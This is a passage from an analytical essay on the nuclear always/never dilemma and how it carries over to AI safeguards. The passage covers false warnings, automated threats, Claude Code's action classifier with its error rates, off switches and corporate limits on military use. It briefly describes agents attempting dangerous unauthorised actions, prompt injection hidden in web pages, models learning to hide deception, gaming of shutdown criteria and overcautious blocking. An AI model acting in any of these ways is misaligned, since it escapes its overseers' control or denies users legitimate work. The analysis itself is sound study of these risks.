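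It is also unclear how anyone would enforce these commitments. Lin considers an international limit on AI in nuclear command practically unverifiable. Satellites that can count missile silos can't see what a program does, and an inspector at the computer could be shown harmless code. In the United States, the quoted sentence of section 1638 says what AI "should not" do but gives no test for it. In February 2025, about two months after the act became law, participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or measures for judging a proposal to add AI to nuclear command. They also knew of none for comparing such a proposal with a simpler change that might achieve as much.

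### What commanders want AI for

General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US Northern Command, came close to defending AI on "always" grounds in testimony to Congress in February 2020. According to Hruby and Miller, he argued for a human on the loop instead of in the loop for detecting nuclear missiles, because waiting for a person would waste the machine's speed.

The 2022 review seems to rule out O'Shaughnessy's proposal, because it is hard to think of anything more critical to informing a president than a warning of incoming missiles. Yet Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" in such promises includes the assessment of early warning. If it does not, the proposal would still be compatible with American policy.

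General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, has spoken of AI's value for secure communications. This is also mainly an "always" argument, since orders can be lost as well as forged. In its 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner quote at length, the command promised to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and repeated, almost word for word, the 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop. Mishra and Reiner see a marked change since the 2018 posture review, which mentioned new technology for displaying and analysing data but not AI directly.

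Faster analysis can serve "never" as well as "always". If software combines radar and satellite data in two minutes instead of five, the president has three more minutes to think, and a false alarm is more likely to be discovered. But if the software also shortens the president's deliberation, by presenting a single high-confidence recommendation, the extra speed works against "never". The command's statement does not distinguish between faster analysis and faster deliberation.

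Pathfinder, a program used by the North American warning command, is an existing example of the more attractive kind. It combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. According to Mishra and Reiner, the data used to stay in separate systems, so nobody saw it all together, and operators can now assess threats faster. Seeing the combined data could help them recognise a real attack and dismiss a false alarm. But a single program now does the comparison that people used to make between separate sources.

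AI may also affect nuclear command indirectly. In 2020 General John Hyten, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the modernised nuclear network and a new command network for conventional forces would have to share information. Many people expect the conventional network to rely on AI to work out what is happening on the battlefield. Hruby and Miller warn that a mistaken analysis could then pass from the conventional network to the nuclear one, which a rule about who may authorise a launch would not prevent.

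The contrast between cautious promises and eager commanders is therefore only partly accurate. O'Shaughnessy's case rested on speed, and the 2025 statement puts speed first, but that statement also commits Strategic Command to human approval. The commanders' remarks on AI quoted in these reports do not use the phrase "always/never". However, these are short extracts about one technology, so they are weak evidence of how commanders talk about the arsenal as a whole.

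### Does a machine make a threat more believable?

A state might automate its weapons to frighten an opponent into giving way, a motive that none of these promises addresses. Threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a machine has less opportunity to back down, so the threat may become more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain.

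Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but does not mention nuclear weapons. The second version, which respondents read next, adds an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses them. Some respondents read about an order that leaves Putin in control, while others read about an order for Russia's AI systems to launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

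In the first two studies, each member of the public saw only one of the two explicit threats. The second study was a harder test because it omitted a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The third study used this milder wording with members of Parliament, who saw both explicit threats in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one that left Putin in control.

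| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults, September 2023 | About 12 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
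| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | 0.6 points higher, not significant | About 9 points lower | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also had a drawback for the country making them, because respondents became more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons.

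The politicians thought a nuclear strike about equally likely under either explicit threat, at just under 40%, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought it easier to justify giving way to one. The difference in willingness may also be due to chance, since it was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, with a p-value of about 0.04, in a sample of 117 people who answered several questions.

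The experiments measure what people say about an imaginary crisis. They also assure respondents that the system exists and is switched on, confirmation that a real government would lack. An opponent who suspected a bluff might be much less impressed. The results support the limited claim that some people in a threatened country would find an automated threat harder to defy, but they do not show that a leader would want to make one. Schwartz and Horowitz returned to the subject as a matter of current policy in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), when arms control agreements had collapsed and China was on course to expand its arsenal from about 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035.

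In Feaver's version of the always/never dilemma, a state accepts the risk of an unwanted launch in order to stay ready, but would gladly avoid it. A state that uses this kind of coercion may instead find the risk useful for intimidating an opponent. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared the situation to two climbers on the same rope, one of whom edges towards the cliff to make the other give in. The first climber does not want to fall but gains from the possibility. Members of the public who feared an accidental launch were responding to the same risk that a designer concerned with "never" would try to remove.

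### A valid order and a false warning

In the automated version of the Estonian crisis, Putin gives the order in advance and a sensor determines when the condition for launch has been met. If the sensor mistook something harmless for NATO aircraft, the launch would follow a valid order and still be a mistake. The same thing can happen when a person approves the launch at the last moment, because requiring human approval ensures that an authorized person made the decision but not that the information behind it was correct.

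The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions of nuclear command: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces. Coded locks and authentication codes protect the directing of forces, and the promises of human control apply mainly to decisions. A false warning enters earlier, during monitoring, and if it leads to an order, the officers who check that order will find it genuine.

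Lin illustrates this with the training tape behind the American false alarm of November 1979. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Lin argues that an AI program built to combine those data would almost certainly have reported an attack, and that a better program would have done so with no less confidence. Only someone who could ask where the data came from would have seen the error.

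He then imagines a chain of command in which software handles everything from the first satellite reading to a confident recommendation, which the national leader approves or rejects. This would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop. But the leader would know only what the system had reported, and automation bias would discourage the leader from doubting it.

Some invented figures show how much depends on the person's independence. Suppose a real attack occurs on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100,000 days there will be about ten false alarms and one real attack, so any given alarm has only about a 9% chance of being real:

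0.99 / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 0.09

Suppose an officer also reviews each alarm. An independent officer, who has other sources of information, rejects 90% of the false alarms but also 20% of the real ones. A deferential officer, who has only the machine's report, rejects 10% of the false alarms and 2% of the real ones.

| Review | False alarms accepted in 100,000 days | Real attacks recognised | Chance that an accepted alarm is real |
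|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 99% | 9% |
| Deferential officer | 9 | 97% | 10% |
| Independent officer | 1 | 79% | 44% |

Both officers are in the loop, but only the independent one makes much difference. That officer also misses more real attacks, so a stricter review protects "never" but somewhat weakens "always". Better software can help with both. If false alarms came only once in a million days, about 91% of alarms would be real even without a review.

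These figures assume that an attack is equally likely every day. In a severe crisis, an attack would be more likely, so people would be right to take an alarm more seriously. But false alarms might also become more common as both sides moved their forces and tested their systems. No one has enough experience of such crises to know the real numbers.

Lin proposes six signs that a use of AI is relatively safe: mistakes do little harm, businesses already do something similar, people have time to check the output, they have a known right answer to check it against, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and the damage can be limited if it fails. Predicting when a part will wear out has most of these signs, but warning of an attack within minutes has few, because the right answer may become known only when the missiles arrive or fail to arrive.

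The original dilemma cannot accommodate this objection if "never" is defined strictly, because the president's order is valid. One remedy is to extend "never" to any launch in response to an attack that is not happening. This still conflicts with "always", since waiting for better evidence prevents mistaken launches but may also allow an enemy to destroy the weapons first. The extension is consistent with the essentials of Feaver's and Sagan's accounts, and Sagan's own cases include false warnings.

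The extension changes which measures count as solutions, which now include independent sources of information and changes to the forces themselves. Lin points out that a country without missiles in vulnerable silos would have less need to launch on warning, and so less to fear from a faulty program, though he takes no position on whether the United States should give up such missiles. Hruby and Miller suggest another safeguard, a declared policy that AI systems advising on a nuclear decision will always include non-nuclear responses among the options.

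Even the wider definition leaves out the president's judgment about whether to order a nuclear strike, which neither "always" nor "never" was meant to cover. A president might receive accurate information about a real but limited attack, choose a massive nuclear response from a list that a program had drawn up, and turn a small war into a catastrophic one, even though the warning was true and the order valid.

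## Interviews and commentary that apply the idea to AI itself

People want an AI system always to carry out proper requests and never to cause a disaster, but a safeguard against disasters may also block proper requests. Writers on AI often discuss parts of this problem but seem rarely to call it the always/never dilemma. The clearest use of the phrase for an audience concerned with AI risk refers to nuclear weapons.

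### What Scharre told 80,000 Hours

In October 2025 Paul Scharre, a co-author of the 2019 paper on automation and the dilemma, gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast often covers advanced AI. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, asked him for the argument in favour of building AI into nuclear command, and he answered with the "always/never dilemma". He said "you always want nuclear weapons to be used" when the president, or whoever else holds the authority, has ordered it, but you "never want" them used without such an order, whether by accident or by a rogue actor.

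Scharre kept the idea that the two demands conflict, explaining that safeguards against an unwanted launch can make an authorised one harder. He thought AI might ease the conflict if militaries used it well. He did not credit anyone for the phrase.

Scharre applied the dilemma only to AI in nuclear command, and did not return to it when the conversation turned to malware that adapts by itself or to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Rodriguez's written summary of the episode reduces the dilemma to one clause and leaves out the conflict between "always" and "never". In the interview the dilemma was a reason to consider AI, but in the summary it is part of what makes Scharre "deeply concerned" about automation. He holds both views, but someone who read only the summary might think the phrase refers to a danger that AI creates.

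Elsewhere in the interview, Scharre described similar problems without naming the dilemma. A commander can tell soldiers that they may defend themselves but must not start a war, and trust them to understand what that means. Scharre doubted that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way. He also discussed AI agents that defend computer networks. A company might hesitate to let such an agent act freely, in case it decided that the staff were the weak point and locked them all out. An attacker who does not care what his software breaks does not have that worry. The company needs its agent to work but also to stay under control, and its caution gives the attacker an advantage.

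Scharre's suggestions for nuclear warning mostly serve the "never" demand. One is to train an AI system that is deliberately biased toward arguing that an alarm is false, so that officers remember to check for a training tape or a research rocket. The drawback is that a persuasive system might also lead officers to dismiss a real attack. He also suggested comparing the outputs of two algorithms trained on different data, much as the United States compares satellite data with radar data. When Rodriguez asked whether a modern chatbot could have reasoned as Petrov did in 1983, Scharre said it might, but the question was how reliably.

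### Launch authority as a model for delegation

*Nuclear Launch Authority*, an unsigned online case study, comes closest to applying the dilemma to AI, though it does not use the phrase "always/never". It contrasts launching without a legitimate order with failing to launch after one, and treats every country's arrangements as a compromise between the two risks. A table labels the American system "Never accidentally" and the Russian one "Always retaliate".

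The study assigns a cost of $50 trillion to an unwanted nuclear war and $10 trillion to a failure to retaliate, then multiplies each by a guessed probability. The resulting expected damage is $600 million a year for the American system and $275 million for the Russian one. The difference comes from Perimeter, which in this calculation cuts the Russian system's chance of failing to retaliate after an attack from about 50% to 5%.

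Even if one accepts the guesses, the comparison is flawed. For the United States, the study starts from a president who orders a launch because of a false alarm, and multiplies by a 1% chance that someone bypasses the coded locks. But the president's order would be valid, so the codes would go out with it and nobody would have to bypass the locks. Without that factor, the expected damage from a mistaken American launch is a hundred times higher, about $10.5 billion a year. Making the same correction to Russia's ordinary chain of command brings the two countries' totals within 10% of each other. The study treats a mistaken order as if it were unauthorised, but the strict definition of "never" distinguishes the two.

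The study's figures for Britain, where the prime minister leaves sealed orders aboard the submarines, also contain an error. Its table lists $210 million, but multiplying its estimated probability of a mistaken British launch, 4.2 in 100,000 a year, by $50 trillion gives $2.1 billion.

The study then draws lessons for other fields, including AI, where the decision is whether to shut down a system. A decision-maker can err by stopping a beneficial system or by missing a dangerous one, and which error is worse depends on what the system can do. The off switch is the thing that must always work, and the AI system is what it acts on, which reverses the roles one might expect. The study also advises that vague shutdown criteria are sometimes safer than published ones, which an AI system or its developer could learn to game. However, outsiders cannot check whether a developer has followed unpublished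 criteria.

### Two engineers on reliability

Two recent essays on reliability and AI safety don't use the phrase "always/never." One of them, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, is by a physicist who now works on AI safety and whose former colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. It replies to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged AI researchers to adopt the safety practices of other professions and to write a detailed specification with acceptable error rates.

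According to the physicist, engineers following those practices establish exactly what a device must do and under what conditions. They build models that predict its performance from its parts, then test it, taking enough measurements to show where the models are wrong. A sensor, for example, has to report a quantity every so many milliseconds with no more than a stated amount of noise. Nobody can write that kind of specification for an AGI that founds and runs a company, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of.

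On this view, the "always" demand has no precise meaning for an AGI, but the "never" demand is as strict as it is for a warhead. The first time such systems have a chance to take power irreversibly, they must behave well without a rehearsal. The physicist compares this to a sensor that friends built for a solar probe, which had to work on its first pass through the sun's corona. The essay concludes that AGI needs this kind of engineering and that nobody yet knows how to do it.

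An obvious reply is to specify only what the system must not do. The physicist answers that a clever system would find loopholes in the letter of any list, and that a system that obeyed the spirit of the rules would need only one rule, "Don't do bad things." This is a good argument against expecting a list to control the system, but a list can also tell people what to test for. The limits Carl Walske set in 1968 gave engineers something to design towards, though they did not make any bomb safer by themselves.

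One commenter on the essay pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications of this kind for their current models. Another suggested building a reliable system from many unreliable copies of a model, so that it would matter less whether any single copy behaved perfectly. This approach depends on the copies failing independently, but they share the same flaws, a problem Scharre had warned about with identical weapons.

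The other essay is *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, ranks dangers by probability and consequence. A well-run refinery routinely accepts a roughly one in 10,000 chance each year that a single hazard will kill someone. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

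The physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk of extinction by a factor of 10 to 100, and that heavy investment in research would reduce it by another factor of 10. Even if the ban achieved the full hundredfold reduction, the two measures together would lower a 5% risk only to one in 20,000, about 17 times Compton's limit.

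This argument concerns only "never", and the engineer acknowledges leaving out the benefits of AI. The engineer argues that a mature industry does not start an operation that it cannot show to be safe enough. A refinery can follow that rule, but nuclear states have an "always" demand because they believe an enemy would exploit their restraint. Governments and companies that fear falling behind a rival in AI may reason the same way.

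The engineer's distinction between evident and hidden failures applies to both demands. A flat tyre is evident as soon as the driver sets off, but a flat spare stays hidden until it is needed. Developers can test whether a model deceives them, but if they then train it to pass those tests, they may teach it to conceal the deception better, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. Nuclear command can also fail in a hidden way, since a government may not discover that its orders cannot get through until it has to send one.

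### Which nuclear lessons AI scholars borrow

Scholars of AI governance borrow a great deal from nuclear history, but mostly from parts other than the always/never dilemma. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear cases or theories to draw lessons for AI, and sorts them by the problem they address.

| Problem | Typical nuclear model | Lesson for AI |
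|---|---|---|
| Early control of a new technology | The atomic scientists' secrecy; the failed Baruch Plan for international control | Secrets leak, and rivals reject plans that lock in one country's lead |
| Rivalry between states | Deterrence; controls on nuclear material | Threaten to disable a rival's AI project; restrict advanced chips |
| International institutions | The International Atomic Energy Agency; arms control treaties | Inspect hardware, since software is hard to verify |
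| Safety rules within a country | Nuclear power regulation and liability law | Make developers show that risks are below a set limit |

Hatz's review does not use the phrase "always/never". The closest it comes is a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI", which appears in Ding's 2024 study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding studied when rivals will share safety technology, not whether such a lock might block an authorized order. He found that complicated devices require more trust because explaining them gives away secrets.

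The absence of the phrase from Hatz's review is only moderate evidence that AI scholars ignore the idea. A review cannot mention everything in 43 works, and Hatz looked for works mainly about AI governance. She also excluded works that argued for extending existing agreements or law to AI weapons and military decision support, where the phrase is more likely to appear.

The dilemma is missing partly because of the nuclear examples scholars choose. Most of the lessons they borrow concern relations between countries rather than one country's control of its own weapons. When they do discuss safety within a country, they look to nuclear power stations. An operator can shut down a reactor that seems unsafe and lose only electricity and money. No enemy is waiting to exploit the shutdown, so the pressure to meet the "always" requirement is much weaker than it is for weapons.

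Hatz argues that comparing two cases can be useful even where they differ, because the differences show which policies will not carry over from one to the other. Readers can test the always/never comparison in the same way.

### A model is not a warhead

*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Yes" and describes nuclear weapons as "dramatically simpler to manage" than AI smarter than people. Several differences matter for the AI systems already in use.

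A popular AI model is in constant use, whereas a warhead sits idle for decades. Constant use makes some failures easier to find. Users complain within hours if a chatbot stops answering, but no one has tested in a real nuclear exchange whether an arsenal meets the "always" requirement. Constant use also makes a small error rate much more serious. Limiting the chance of a nuclear detonation to one in a million per accident is strict for bombs because accidents are rare. If a company's agents took 100 million actions a day, the same error rate would mean 100 errors a day.

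Most checks on an American launch order are meant to confirm that it came from the president. An AI model takes instructions from millions of people, nearly all of them entitled to give them, so knowing who is asking helps much less, and safeguards have to be based on the request itself. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent reads for a user, which is fairly similar to forging a launch order.

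The "never" demand is also much vaguer for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and governments agree that an accidental one would be a disaster. But AI companies write their own lists of forbidden outcomes, and the same request for information about a virus could come from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist.

Finally, too much caution usually does less harm with AI agents than with nuclear weapons. When a safeguard wrongly stops an agent, the user is annoyed and tries again, but a lock that wrongly stops a nuclear retaliation may leave the country without its deterrent. There is still a trade-off with agents, but choosing a side is easier when one error is minor and the other is catastrophic. The comparison with nuclear weapons is closer when an agent's failure to act could also be disastrous, as with one that defends a hospital's network.

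### A safeguard with two published error rates

Despite these differences, a safeguard on an AI system can still fail in two opposite ways, by blocking something harmless or by allowing something dangerous. The AI company Anthropic has published how often both failures occur for one widely used safeguard. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each command that might do damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, describes a replacement in which a second AI model approves the commands.

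The check has two stages. A quick filter, told to block if in doubt, reviews each action that is not plainly safe. If it flags an action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic measured wrongful blocks on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that its user had not authorised.

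| Arrangement | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic acknowledges that the two errors "trade off against each other". If an agent attempted 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, the quick filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and let through fewer than one dangerous one on average. Both stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and let through nearly two dangerous ones. The second stage would spare users about 800 interruptions for each additional dangerous action it allowed. With only 52 cases, though, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

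In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This resembles the nuclear problem of recognising a valid order, except that the doubt is about what the order covers rather than who gave it.

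A human check may not do better than an automatic one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in which the company hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. Requiring both to approve would have raised the figure only to about 90%, because the testers caught just six commands that the automatic check had allowed. The testers also stopped a smaller share as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

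The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the result is weak evidence of how an officer in a nuclear bunker would behave. But it shows that a human in the loop may add almost nothing when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless. The August figures do not include a new rate of wrongful blocks, so the 89% measures only one side of the trade-off. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

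Anthropic made a very different choice for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published in August 2026, explains that the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected many wrongful blocks and knew they would frustrate legitimate researchers, but considered the possible misuse catastrophic. The blocked questions went to a less capable model, so researchers still received some kind of answer.

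Both choices make sense under the rule for responding to a doubtful missile warning, which is to compare the expected harm of each possible mistake. Here the two mistakes are blocking a harmless request and allowing a dangerous one.

If allowing a dangerous request does 100 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the safeguard should block any request that is more than about 1% likely to be dangerous. If it does a million times as much harm, the threshold drops to one in a million, and the safeguard might have to block most questions about viruses. The rule doesn't account for who is harmed by each kind of error. A government that controls nuclear weapons would suffer from both kinds. An AI company loses customers when it blocks too much, but much of the harm from blocking too little may fall on people outside the company.

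### Failing the task and accepting the off switch

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its future models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described it as a kind of constitution in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the draft bans certain actions and that Microsoft asked for comments on it.

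One drawback of banning an action is that a model has to fail any task it can finish only by taking that action.

Such a ban settles the conflict by ranking "never" above "always". Nuclear planners have not been able to do that, because an arsenal that fails whenever there is doubt would not deter anyone. Microsoft can do it because an unfinished task is usually harmless. But if an agent stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new system, the result may be worse than if it had finished or never started. A rule that requires a model to fail must therefore also specify how the model should leave things in a safe state.

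According to Revell, the draft also aims to keep the development of superintelligence under meaningful human control. That would require an off switch, which raises the always/never dilemma again. The model must always stop when an authorized person orders it to, and never when anyone else does. An attacker who could forge the order might switch off an agent that was defending a network. An Air Force general once raised the same objection to coded locks on missiles. Requiring several checks before a shutdown would make the switch harder to abuse, but it might then not work in time.

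### Who may authorise a use

A requirement that humans stay in control leaves open which humans should have that control. Feaver made civilian control a separate demand for this reason, and a dispute in early 2026 raised the question for AI. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The dispute concerned contract terms and the law, and the phrase "always/never" does not seem to have been part of it.

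The dilemma nevertheless describes the two positions quite well. For the department, a model that might refuse a lawful order fails the "always" demand. Anthropic wanted certain things never to happen, even on a lawful order. Its "never" is broader than Feaver's or Sagan's, which a valid order does not violate even if it is unwise.

Engineers at Sandia built the coded locks, but the government kept the codes. An AI company that limits what its models may do, through a contract or training, is closer to a manufacturer that keeps a key. One objection is that nobody elected the company, and a government should not need a supplier's permission to act within the law. In the company's defense, the law may not yet cover what a new technology makes possible, and the developer may know better than a general how often its models make mistakes. The point about mistakes is stronger for autonomous weapons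 than for surveillance, which people would object to even if the model made none.

Civilian control does not clearly favour either side. Elected leaders and the civilians they appoint run the Department of Defense, while Anthropic's managers are civilians who hold no public office. President Truman could settle the custody dispute of 1948 because the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission both answered to him. A private company, by contrast, can decline to sell, and the government can then buy from a competitor that sets fewer conditions.
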